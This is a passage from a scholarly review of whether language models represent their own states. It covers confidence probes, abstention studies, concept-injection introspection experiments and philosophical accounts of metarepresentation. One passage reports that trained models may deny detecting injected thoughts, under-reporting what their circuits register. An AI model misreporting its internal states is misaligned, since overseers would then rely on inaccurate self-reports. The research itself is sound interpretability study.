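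Even successful transfer could be explained without information about confidence. Giving a high rating, answering and declining to delegate are all assertive responses, so a direction that makes the model generally bolder would increase all three. Kumaran's finding that confidence tracks commitment more than correctness is compatible with this explanation. A useful test would reverse the usual response, for instance by telling the model to say "yes" if unsure and "no" if sure. If the direction carries information about confidence, steering towards confidence should then produce more "no" answers. We would have no reason to expect this if the direction only made the model bolder.

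### Information that the model leaves unused

Models also fail to act on information that a probe can read easily. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with several steps and replaced an earlier result in the model's own turn with a wrong number. A probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five versions tested, and above 0.91 on kinds of error that were absent from its training. Yet the four versions that did not reason at length gave 258 replies each and never hedged. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave almost only extreme values, and answers with high and low scores were wrong about equally often.

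The probe also did only about as well as chance at predicting whether a planted error would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. So it detects something closer to "an earlier number is wrong" than to "I am about to get this wrong". The first is a fact about the text, regardless of who did the arithmetic. Goel and colleagues did not intervene on the probe's direction, so the models may use the information in some way the study did not measure. But it did not lead them to hedge or give more informative confidence scores, as it should if it were in general use.

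Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar gap between detecting that a question has no definite answer and declining to answer it. About 1,000 of some 3,400 test questions were unanswerable, for example because they asked about the future or were matters of opinion. By layer 15, a probe could separate answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two kinds. A probe for whether the model would correctly decline reached only 74.1 per cent. The model declined 24 per cent of the unanswerable questions and 27 per cent of the answerable ones, so its refusals hardly followed the distinction. It also did not decline more often when the signal was stronger. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered were slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the direction than those it declined. Answerability is again a property of the question. The model may also use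 the signal for something else, such as recognising that a question calls for an opinion.

Models can also fail to use the confidence they state. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100, much like λ in the scoring rule above. The models' stated confidence was informative enough to support a good policy for when to abstain, but they mostly failed to follow one. They kept answering at high penalties and lost far more points than they would have by abstaining whenever their stated confidence was too low. The models in phase 4 of the abstention study did better, perhaps because the prompt gave them the threshold. A model given only the penalty has to work out the threshold and then apply it, so a failure could come from either step.

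### Acting on a belief without representing it

The evidence for flexible use is mixed. In the best cases, the same internal direction affects both ratings and delegation, and instructions change what a model does at a given level of confidence. A fixed link from one cue to one response cannot explain these results. They suggest that the model has a state whose content it can use for different purposes, which makes the state more like a fuel gauge than a float valve.

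A signal can be used flexibly and still have first-order content. For example, the belief that it will probably rain is about the weather, whether it leads someone to take an umbrella or cancel a picnic. Similarly, "this question is hard" is about the question, and it would give a model good reason to state low confidence, abstain or delegate to a capable teammate. Ackerman's controls make this explanation less likely but do not exclude it, because they cover a question's length, topic and ratings, and the question contains much other evidence of its difficulty. A stricter control would be a second model's uncertainty about the same question, as in the self-specific information test.

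Some results suggest that the signal reflects more than the question's difficulty. GPT-4o's confidence with the options in one particular order predicted whether it would abstain much better than its average accuracy over many orders did. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues could read almost nothing about confidence from the end of the question, before the answer options appeared. The signal seems to depend on how the model evaluates those options.

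But "Canberra is probably right" is also the result of evaluating the options, and it is a belief about Australia that can be held with more or less confidence. A person who is 60 per cent confident in it can bet accordingly without thinking "I am only 60 per cent sure". Either thought would lead to the same bet, and either would lead a model to give the same rating and make the same choice about whether to delegate. Researchers who study animal metacognition face a similar problem when an animal declines a difficult trial.

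A task could separate the two thoughts only if the origin of the confidence mattered. Suppose researchers trained a model on false information about capital cities and then told it that its memory for capitals was unreliable. The warning might not change its confidence in "Sydney". If the model could use that confidence as information about itself, it should delegate when the answer came from memory, but answer when the prompt contained a reliable atlas entry. It would have to do this even when its confidence was equally strong in both cases, which requires information about where the confidence came from as well as how strong it is.

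## Does reporting on its own activations show that a model represents them?

Tests of abstention and delegation don't show whether a model is using information about itself or about the question. Some researchers have tested this more directly by asking models about their own activations. A correct answer is evidence of self-knowledge only if the model couldn't have worked it out from the prompt.

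### Labels computed from activations

In a task that Ji-An and colleagues devised in 2025, and that Singh and colleagues later re-examined, a model has to predict labels that come from its own activations. The researchers ran sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" through Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how far each activation pointed along a chosen direction and divided the sentences into high and low groups. They then gave the model a series of sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. Some directions came from a probe for moral violations, and others from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most.

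The model did better than chance, and Ji-An and colleagues concluded that it could monitor its activations. But the model could also have learned from the examples that kind sentences get one label and cruel sentences the other. To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The new direction still divides the activations into two groups, but the groups no longer correspond to anything obvious in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. For the principal components, a classifier given only the input embeddings did at least as well as the model.

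The shuffled labels are a demanding control. A model might have access to directions that it uses, such as one for cruelty, but not to an arbitrary one, just as people can report that they are hungry but not what a random set of their neurons is doing. So the result shows that the original task doesn't require access to the model's activations, but not that the model lacks such access.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used a related task about conflicting beliefs. The prompt might state that Rome is the capital of France, while the model has learned that it is Paris. To measure how strongly the model's activations support each answer b, they copied the activation h from each layer l and each step i of its reply into a new prompt, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the continuation mentioned b:

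dominance of b = (1 / nL) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢₗ, b)

Here n is the number of steps, L is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if the continuation mentions b and 0 if it doesn't. They sorted the scores into three groups and asked the models to predict the group. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the input embeddings of only two words, the subject and the false answer ("France" and "Rome"), with nothing to indicate that a prompt contained a conflict.

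| Accuracy at predicting the group | Model | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The classifier learned from about 450 examples and the models from 30, so this isn't a fair comparison. But the classifier's result shows that the two words contain enough information to match the models' accuracy, perhaps because the scores depend on how common the names are. Both tasks therefore fail the self-specific information test.

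### Injecting a concept that isn't in the prompt

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by choosing what to put into the activations. To get a vector for "bread", for example, he recorded a Claude model's activation on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activation on the same request about other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. On those trials, he added the vector to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

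The text is the same whether or not there is an injection, and the same for every concept. In terms of mutual information,

I(injection, prompt) = 0

A person or another language model with only the prompt could do no better than guess whether a concept had been injected. Always answering "yes" would be wrong on every control trial. If a model says "yes" more often on injected trials than on control trials, the difference must come from its activations. Concept injection therefore passes the self-specific information test by design. No experiment on naturally occurring ignorance or confidence can do this, because those states always depend partly on the question.

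Once the model starts to write, it could infer the injection from its own words, because steering towards "bread" makes a model write about bread. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. It reported no injections in 100 control trials.

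The same vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", which is evidence against the explanation that steering just makes a model say "yes" more often. The model also reported injections at about the same rate when the prompt allowed it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. This suggests that it doesn't claim to detect a thought just so that it can talk about the injected concept, such as bread.

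### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true |
| Grounding | The description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would change it |
| Internality | The influence does not pass through text that the model has already written |
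| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its state before or while reporting it, and does not just put the state into words |

Successful concept injection trials provide good evidence for the first three, but Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for the fourth is indirect. When asked what it is thinking about, a model steered with a vector for love may say "I am thinking about love" because the steering favours the word "love". The vector doesn't favour the word "yes" in the same way, so Lindsey argues that the model must have recognised something about its state before saying that it noticed an unexpected thought.

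But the rule that prints "my activations were altered" also needs a step between the injection and the report, and that step is only a comparison with a threshold. A yes-or-no question can show that some processing takes place between the state and the report. To find out whether the result represents the state, we need to know more about the mechanism.

### How Gemma detects an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model reported an injection on about 39 per cent of these trials and never on control trials. Several other wordings of the prompt also produced no false alarms, but one that asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual did.

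The researchers first looked for features that push the model towards answering "No", which they called gate features. The most important one, in layer 45, is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger. When they restored the gate features to their normal values during injected trials, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the values from injected trials into control trials, the model reported injections in up to 25 per cent of them. Features that push towards "Yes" had almost no effect. The model therefore reports an injection mainly because something has switched off its default answer, much as recognising a name switches off the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

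Features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, switch the gates off. They become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and different concepts activate different ones, so removing a few makes little difference. Removing all of them roughly doubled the activity of the main gate.

A simplified example shows why this arrangement can detect many kinds of disturbance. Let x be how far an injection moves the activation along one direction. One carrier responds to positive changes and another to negative ones, and both suppress the gate:

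e₁ = max(0, x)

e₂ = max(0, −x)

gate = max(0, 10 − 3(e₁ + e₂))

The gate has a value of 10 when x is 0, 4 when x is 2 or −2, and 0 when x is 4 or −4. If the model outputs "No" whenever the gate is above 5, it will detect a change of 2 in either direction. With enough carriers, it could detect changes in many directions through the same few gates. A detector that only measured x could not do this, because its reading would rise for a change in one direction and fall for a change in the other.

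The real model can also detect opposite changes. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that it usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors in each direction. For 23 per cent of the pairs, both injections triggered a report. Macar and colleagues also ruled out vector length as the reason the model detects some concepts better than others. So the circuit is more sophisticated than the rule about long vectors.

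The circuit's individual parts look less like self-knowledge. Many gate features are active in or just before negative answers to questions. Some carriers have ordinary content related to the injected concept, such as geological terms for "granite", and others are active on interjections and changes of topic in informal text. None of these features seems to mean "my activations have changed". If anything in the circuit does, it is presumably the overall effect of the carriers on the gates.

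### The role of preference training

The base version of Gemma, before chat training, reported injections on about 40 per cent of injected trials and 42 per cent of control trials, so its reports didn't distinguish the two. The main gate also responded much more weakly in this version.

Macar and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model released at several stages of training, to find out which part of training made the difference. Training the model to imitate good answers did not help. The improvement came with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In the researchers' own training runs, the detection rate was 14 percentage points above the false alarm rate after DPO, but about 14 points below it after training only on the better answers. No single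 subject in the training data was necessary for DPO to work.

It is not clear why this kind of training has this effect. Models do not encounter concept injections in ordinary training, so the circuit must have developed for some other purpose or as a by-product. It might detect replies that don't fit the conversation, for example. This makes it harder to argue that the circuit's function is to detect tampering and that it therefore represents tampering.

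Training can also keep a model from reporting what the circuit detects. With weaker injections, removing the direction that controls refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The model may have learned to deny having thoughts at all, so its ordinary reports probably underestimate how often it detects an injection.

### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

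The circuit explains how Gemma detects an injection but not how it names the injected concept. Restoring the gates' normal values greatly reduced detection, but it had much less effect on naming when the researchers started Gemma's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought. Naming also worked best with injections in later layers, where a vector for "bread" can make the model say "bread" without detecting anything unusual.

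Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, which often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 75 per cent were "apple". The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones appeared after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped injecting the concept before the reply began, Qwen detected injections almost as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. When the injection continued during the reply, it seems to have gradually pushed Qwen towards the right word.

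The detection signal in these models therefore depends little on the particular concept. It could still be a metarepresentation, just as you can know that someone has been through your desk without knowing what they moved. But the less specific a signal is, the more things it could be about.

Qwen's other answers suggest that its signal may be very unspecific. In many layers, steering made it as likely to say that a researcher had injected a thought into another model as into itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where its answers about its own thoughts stood out. With one of these settings, Qwen still said on 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes on 16 per cent. It reported injected thoughts more often than either of these, so the effect isn't just a willingness to agree with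 strange suggestions. But a signal that meant "my activations have changed" would not explain why Qwen said yes to the question about the cow.

### Whether and where

Free-form replies make it hard to separate detection from guessing, so *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* used a task with only 11 possible answers. The prompt listed ten numbered words. The researchers injected a concept at one of them, or at none, and the model had to answer with the affected word's number or "none". They looked only at the first token of the answer, so the model could not use anything it had written. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right word on 44 to 66 per cent of injected trials, where guessing among the ten would give 10 per cent. The researchers had selected the concepts that each model located best, so these figures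 describe favourable cases.

Researchers found two groups of attention heads. Gate heads in the middle layers determine whether the model reports an injection, and one or two router heads in a later layer determine which word it names. The researchers took two trials with injections at different words and copied the gate heads' outputs from one and the router heads' outputs from the other. The model named the word from the router heads' trial 38 to 40 per cent of the time and the word from the gate heads' trial 3 to 5 per cent of the time. When they reset the gate heads to their values without an injection, the model often answered "none", even though the router heads still had information about the location.

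The researchers see this as support for a "functional metacognitive interpretation". If an injection at the sixth word simply pushed the model towards "6", the location information alone should have produced that answer. Instead, another process controls whether the model reports the location. They don't regard anomaly detection as a rival explanation, because on Lindsey's criteria it can be the first stage of introspection.

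This interpretation sets a fairly low standard for metacognition. A burglar alarm may have one circuit that controls whether it rings and another that lights up the room number, and the first may be able to shut off the whole system. The alarm still represents, at most, that there is a burglar in room six. Two stages of processing show that the report isn't a direct translation of the disturbance, but not that either stage represents the disturbance as a change in the model's own activations.

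A control experiment shows a limit to how general the detector is. Injecting random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors produced no more reports than injecting nothing, and the models located at most 7 per cent of the random vectors. The researchers conclude that the mechanism responds to what they injected and not just to the size of the disturbance. This is compatible with the wrong guesses in larger models, because a mechanism can respond to concept vectors and not to random ones without identifying the concept. The contrast may be exaggerated, since the concepts were selected and the random directions were not. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 reported 9 of 100 random vectors, but only when they were much stronger than the concept vectors it detected best.

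### Faking an injection with the prompt

An injected concept is usually out of place in the conversation, so the model's report could be tracking anything unusual, whatever its cause, rather than the injection specifically. The cue test would distinguish these possibilities by introducing something unusual without an injection.

Singh and colleagues did this with a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and started the prompt with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with [concept]." In one version, the models could answer only that there was or wasn't an injected thought. In another, they could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows one result from each version, as percentages of trials.

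| What the researchers did | Model answered "nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B: nothing | 100 | 0 | Not an option |
| Gemma 3 27B: injection | 87 | 11 | Not an option |
| Gemma 3 27B: manipulated prompt | 52 | 49 | Not an option |
| Llama 3.1 70B: nothing | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B: injection | 22 | 40 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B: manipulated prompt | 55 | 17 | 28 |

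Gemma reported an injected thought over four times as often when the researchers had only manipulated the prompt. Llama usually detected a real injection, but attributed it to the prompt about as often as to its activations. Its answers also changed with the wording of the instructions. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports are compatible with a general sensitivity to irregularity.

The result for Gemma is hard to interpret. A model that reads that it can't stop thinking about sushi, and whose only other option is to say that nothing has happened, could reasonably report an injected thought just by understanding the sentence, without using the circuit that detects injections. Gemma also detected only 11 per cent of the real injections, compared with 39 per cent in the study of the circuit, so the experiment may not have used the settings at which the circuit works best.

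Llama's result is more informative because it could choose between the two explanations. It missed more than half of the manipulated prompts but only about a fifth of the injections, which a detector that treated every irregularity alike would not explain. Llama seems to respond more strongly to changes in its activations, but when it detected such a change, it was poor at identifying whether the change came from inside or outside.

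A model also would not need to know this to have a metarepresentation. Singh and colleagues point out that a system could represent its own states without knowing where they came from, and that it could correctly identify their source just by recognising a characteristic pattern. Their experiment counts against the claim that the reports specifically track tampering, but it does not directly test whether the model represents its own states. A more direct test would check whether manipulated prompts suppress the same gate features as injections do.

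### Mistaking an injected thought for something seen

The other half of the cue test is to tamper with the activations without making them seem out of place. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi et al., 2026) came close to this with models that accept images. On each trial, the model had to name the main object in the image, say whether there was an injected thought, and name the thought.

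In 35 per cent of trials with a plain grey image, Gemma 3 27B reported and named an injected concept without claiming to see it. It gave three false alarms in 972 trials. Steering alone doesn't explain this, because the model named the concept only 3 per cent of the time when the researchers asked for the first word that came to mind. Five other models did not show a comparable ability.

The researchers then injected concepts at the positions where the model processes the image, using vectors derived from pictures. At one layer, Gemma claimed to see the absent object in 47 to 49 per cent of trials, but reported an injected thought in no more than 2 per cent. Random vectors at the same positions led it to report an injection in up to 46 per cent of trials, although these vectors were stronger. The model can therefore report some disturbances in its image processing, but it usually doesn't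 report those that resemble a real object.

A signal for altered activations should have been active in both cases. A signal for things that don't fit would be active for the random vectors and inactive for the convincing object, which matches the model's reports. This is evidence against the more specific content, altered activations, but it comes from reports and not from the circuit itself. The reports also change easily with wording. When the researchers removed a sentence explaining that an injected thought is separate from the image, correct reports on the grey image fell from 35 to 10 per cent, and Gemma claimed to see the concept on 65 per cent of trials. With another wording, it reported injected thoughts on 93 per cent of ordinary pictures, such as the thought "temptation" for a picture of an apple.

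### Using a past state to check an answer

In the known circuit, the gates mainly raise or lower the chance of answering "No". Nobody has shown that their activity also makes the model less confident or more careful, which the use test requires. But Lindsey found a different case in which a model seems to use its earlier activations for a practical purpose.

He gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for a word that came to mind, and then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it normally said the answer was an accident. But if he injected the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the original sentence, it more often accepted the answer as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Neither injecting an unrelated concept nor injecting "bread" after the answer had this effect.

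So whether the model accepts an answer depends on its activations before the answer, not just on the text. This is closer to using a state as information about oneself than answering "yes" to a question about injected thoughts is. But there is a simpler explanation: the model may only check whether "bread" matches the concepts that were active earlier, as it might check whether a word fits a paragraph. A match between two representations of bread is enough to produce the right answer, even if the model doesn't represent one of them as its intention. The effect was also strongest in an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts, so it probably relies on a different mechanism and doesn't show that the known circuit passes the use test.

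### What could "something is unusual" be about?

The strongest reason to call Gemma's circuit a monitor is that it combines signals from many kinds of disturbance. The carriers respond to different concepts, but they all act on the same gates and produce the same report. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should generalise in roughly this way. The circuit also explains some of the model's mistakes. Gemma detected "trees" on 97 per cent of trials and "monuments" on none, and the injections it tended to miss suppressed the main gate less. One can describe the misses as cases in which the circuit wrongly indicated that processing was normal.

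On the other hand, an unusual combination of concepts can be a fact about the text. A visitor may sense that something is off in a familiar room without being able to say what, but the feeling is still about the room. Similarly, a detector for concepts that don't fit the conversation would help a model understand text, and it would also respond to many injected concepts.

The cause of a signal can differ from what the signal represents. If somebody has drugged the visitor, the cause of the odd feeling is in the visitor's brain, but the feeling is still about the room, and it is mistaken. So a defender can't show that the signal is about the model's state just by pointing out that, on injected trials, the prompt is ordinary and only that state is unusual. If the signal is about the conversation, the circuit's response to an injection is a false alarm, and it becomes a correct report about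 the model's state only because the researchers asked about injected thoughts.

As with the known-entity features, the error test cannot distinguish between these descriptions. The cue test favours describing the circuit as a detector of things that don't fit, although nobody has yet applied it directly to the gates and carriers. The circuit passes the self-specific information test more convincingly than any of the other signals, since the prompt contains no information about the injection. But it most clearly shows that a model can detect and report some changes in its activations, which the model could do without representing the changes as its own.

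## Could signals this simple still be metarepresentations?

The brain may contain a metarepresentation simpler than any of the signals described so far. When a monkey gets an unexpected squirt of juice, dopamine neurons in its midbrain fire in a burst. Once the monkey has learned that a sound comes before the juice, the neurons respond to the sound instead of the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, they fire less than usual when it was due. Neuroscientists call this a reward prediction error signal because it gives the difference between the reward the animal received and the reward it expected.

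In *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational* (2012), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that a reward prediction error signal is about another representation, even though it is a single number. If he is right, a signal in a language model could also be a metarepresentation despite being simple.

### How a single number could be about a representation

In the simplest version, an animal stores an estimate V of the average reward that an action brings. After taking the action and receiving a reward r, it calculates the error δ and corrects the estimate:

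δ = r − V

V ← V + αδ

The learning rate α determines how far each error moves the estimate V. If V is 0.4 and the reward is 1, the error is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, V rises to 0.46.

Shea counts a state as a metarepresentation if whether it is correct depends partly on the content of another representation. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post about the paper, illustrates this with a price tag. Someone who says the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is describing a representation but not its content, while someone who says the price is lower than last week's is describing its content. The rule that prints "my activations were altered" would fail this criterion even if it did represent the length of a vector, because the length, like the type of printer, is not part of the representation's content.

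The estimate V is a first-order representation because it is about reward. The error signal matches the gap between V and the latest reward, so a process that raises or lowers V in proportion to the signal makes V more accurate over many trials. According to the argument, explaining why the animal learns successfully therefore requires treating a signal of 0.6 as correct when V is 0.6 below that reward, a condition that depends on V's content. On Shea's account, the signal is both a description (the estimate was too low by this much) and an instruction (raise it accordingly).

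In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Pain and Mann (2024) apply the same argument to a theory on which the whole brain constantly predicts its own input and passes on the errors. They rely on teleosemantics, which explains a signal's content by what evolution or learning selected its sender and receiver to do. In their version, the error signal is about one particular prediction, not the model of the world that produced it. They don't regard this theory of the brain as settled.

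### Could the signal just mean "better than usual"?

Shea considers ways to interpret the signal without treating it as a metarepresentation. An obvious one is that the signal means "this reward was better than the action usually brings", which is a fact about the world. Suppose the action brings a reward of 1 on 70 per cent of trials and nothing on the rest, so its true average is 0.7, but the animal's estimate is still 0.4.

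| Signal | After a reward of 1 | After no reward | Average over many trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus the animal's estimate | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Reward minus the true average | +0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |

A signal that correctly gave the difference from the true average would average zero whatever the animal believed, so it would never move the estimate from 0.4 towards 0.7. The animal learns only because the signal depends on the animal's own estimate. If the signal meant "better than usual", it would be wrong on exactly the trials where it corrects the animal's estimate.

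A different deflationary view, which is harder to refute, denies that the error has any content and treats it as a step in a subtraction, with no more meaning than the movement of a float valve. Imagine a drug that adds 0.3 to every error. The estimate would then settle at 1.0 instead of 0.7, and a natural explanation is that the signal kept representing the estimate as too low after it had become accurate. Shea relies on explanations of this form in a reply to critics, arguing that correct representation explains success, misrepresentation explains failure, and this helps determine what a state represents. But the arithmetic predicts the same result without mentioning misrepresentation, so a sceptic may see no need for a representational explanation.

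If we grant that the signal has content, it does well on all four tests. The same juice produces different signals in animals with different estimates. The learning process uses the signal to revise the estimate. The signal drops when expected juice is missing, even though there is no reward to respond to. A false signal would also explain a false estimate. So the tests don't require language, concepts or a sense of self, and a system far simpler than a language model could pass them.

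### Why correlation sets the bar too low

Some philosophers and neuroscientists hold that a state represents whatever it correlates with best. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, argue that such theories cannot distinguish metarepresentations from ordinary perception. When you see a red object moving, your visual system first represents its colour and its motion separately and then combines them. The combined state responds to the object only through the two earlier ones. For any chain X → Y → Z of this kind, information theory guarantees that

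I(X, Z) ≤ I(Y, Z)

The combined state therefore carries at least as much information about the two earlier representations as about the object. It could just as well be a metarepresentation of them if correlation were the only test.

This problem is especially serious in a transformer because a feature in layer 9 depends entirely on the residual stream that comes out of layer 8. The feature therefore can't carry more information about a name's rarity than about that stream. If a feature represents whatever it correlates with best, the unknown-entity feature would count as a metarepresentation, but so would a feature that is active on French text.

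Sebastián and Artiga also describe the opposite mistake, which is to take a state about perceptions to be about the world. Suppose a state monitors your perceptions of red and becomes active only for the most reliable ones. It will then indicate red objects better than the perceptions do, although it is about the perceptions. Likewise, the post-answer confidence signal in Gemma correlates with whether the answer is true, but a signal about how well the model's own knowledge supports the answer would also correlate with truth. What a signal is about must therefore depend partly on how the rest of the system uses it, as in Shea's argument.

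### Carruthers: uncertainty without thoughts about uncertainty

Pain and Mann describe an experiment in which monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. A correct choice earned a drink and a wrong one earned nothing, but the monkeys could instead choose a safe target that always gave about 80 per cent as much drink. They chose the safe target more often when the direction was hard to judge. One possible explanation is that the monkeys knew they were unsure.

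Peter Carruthers has long argued that such behaviour has a simpler explanation, because beliefs and desires come in different strengths. If a monkey expects the left-hand target to yield a drink with a probability of 0.6, choosing it is worth 0.6 of a drink, while the safe option is worth 0.8. The monkey can compare these values without representing its own belief. *Comparative Metacognition* (Carruthers and Williams, 2019) describes such responses as first-order estimates of risk.

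Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, distinguishes two kinds of process that researchers often call metacognition. Executive processes monitor and control other processes, for example by directing attention or searching memory, while metarepresentational processes represent them. In some experiments, an animal can decline a memory test if it has forgotten what was on the screen. It could be following the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X comes from a memory image, and declining when it has no image. A person doing the same might say "I opted out because I couldn't remember". For cases of uncertainty, Carruthers suggests that the animal mentally rehearses pressing a key, expects the action to fail, and feels bad about it. On this account, the animal represents the screen, the key and the reward, and doesn't need to represent its own mental states.

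The first-order explanation predicts that people who have difficulty representing mental states, such as some people with autism or schizophrenia, should still opt out at the right times but be less accurate when they explicitly judge their own uncertainty. Carruthers had not seen anyone test this. If the two abilities were always impaired together, the explanation would look weaker.

Carruthers also proposed a gatekeeping mechanism to explain why animals seek more information when two options are nearly equal. The mechanism stops the slightly stronger plan from winning automatically. Critics reasonably object that a mechanism that checks whether other processes are ready to produce a good response is already metacognitive. Carruthers can answer that it is executive rather than metarepresentational, but then he and his critics may agree about everything the mechanism does.

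His position is also partly compatible with Shea's. In later work he criticises Shea's examples but accepts that a creature could represent its own mental processes without a concept of mind. He thinks the most plausible cases are appraisals of whether a mental effort is worth making.

### Proust and Rosenthal

Proust agrees with Carruthers that an animal can decline a hard trial without any metarepresentation, which for her is a representation about the meaning of another one, but she disagrees that this makes the behaviour first-order. In her view, humans and a few other species evaluate their own mental performance through feelings, such as having a name on the tip of one's tongue. In *How does metacognition work?*, Proust explains that the brain predicts success from the dynamics of the vehicle, meaning the physical activity that carries a thought, without inspecting what the thought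 is about. A memory search that starts quickly and strongly will probably succeed, whether it concerns a capital city or a colleague's name. She has compared the resulting feelings to traffic lights, which stop and direct cars without referring to them.

Shea and Proust thus both allow for simple self-directed signals that need no concepts, but only Shea calls them metarepresentations.

David Rosenthal's higher-order theory of consciousness requires much more. As Sebastián and Artiga summarise it, the awareness that makes a mental state conscious is a belief-like state about oneself, roughly "I am seeing red". A reward prediction error doesn't attribute anything to anyone, so it is not a higher-order thought. But Rosenthal is trying to explain consciousness, and he has argued that metacognition and the higher-order states in his theory have little in common beyond being higher-order. That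 is a reason to be cautious about treating self-monitoring in language models as evidence for his kind of theory. It also means that his strict requirement need not apply to metarepresentation in general.

All of these views come from work on people and animals, so applying them to language models takes some extrapolation:

| View | Entropy neuron | Unknown-entity feature | Post-answer confidence signal |
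|---|---|---|---|
| Shea: is another representation's content part of what makes the signal correct? | Only if it responds to errors in the distribution | Only if it tracks missing facts and not unfamiliar names | Plausibly, but the representation may be the written answer |
| Carruthers: do we need a state about a mental state to explain the behaviour? | No | No | No |
| Proust: does the signal evaluate the system's own performance? | Doubtful, since nothing uses it to choose what to do | Possibly, like a feeling of unfamiliarity | Probably, if it leads the model to keep or change its answer |
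| Rosenthal: does the system ascribe a state to itself? | No | No evidence | No evidence |

Proust's view fits the unknown-entity feature better than one might expect. The length of a name's embedding separated invented names from real ones fairly well before any layer had processed them, and length is a property of the vehicle. If the feature relies partly on cues like this, it would resemble the feelings she describes. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the speed of a memory search, an important cue in people, has no direct counterpart within a single step.

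### Is correcting a representation enough?

There is a good argument that the entropy neuron counts as a metarepresentation, although it looks like the weakest of the three candidates. The output distribution is arguably a representation itself. A probability of 0.87 represents how likely a token is to come next, and it is inaccurate if tokens with that probability turn up only 67 per cent of the time. Training favours neurons that make these probabilities more accurate. A neuron that flattens overconfident distributions therefore seems to have much the same role as a reward prediction error. It would combine the description "this distribution is too confident" with the instruction "flatten it".

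But a component can have the job of correcting a representation without representing the error. In warm weather the rod of a pendulum clock expands, and the clock runs slow. Some clockmakers fixed this by hanging a jar of mercury on the rod. The mercury also expands, which raises the pendulum's centre of mass and cancels the effect. The clock's hands represent the time, and the mercury keeps them accurate by making a correction that varies with the temperature. But the mercury responds to heat, not to errors in the displayed time, so it does nothing to correct the clock if somebody moves the hands forward by an hour.

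This suggests a measurement. In Shea's example, raising the estimate by 0.1 while keeping the reward the same lowers the error signal by 0.1. For an entropy neuron, researchers could keep the text the same, change how peaked the distribution would be without the neuron, and check whether the neuron becomes more active as overconfidence grows. The known experiments don't measure this directly, but the strongest neuron looks more like the mercury because it responds to a general signal of repetition.

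The two cases also differ in whether the signal has an existing estimate to act on. An animal has its estimate before the reward arrives and uses it to choose actions, whereas an entropy neuron adds its vector before the model has produced any probabilities. The overconfident distribution it supposedly corrects appears only when a researcher removes the neuron and calculates what the model would have predicted. One can reply that the residual stream already represents that distribution implicitly, but then the neuron is helping to form a prediction at least as much as it is assessing one.

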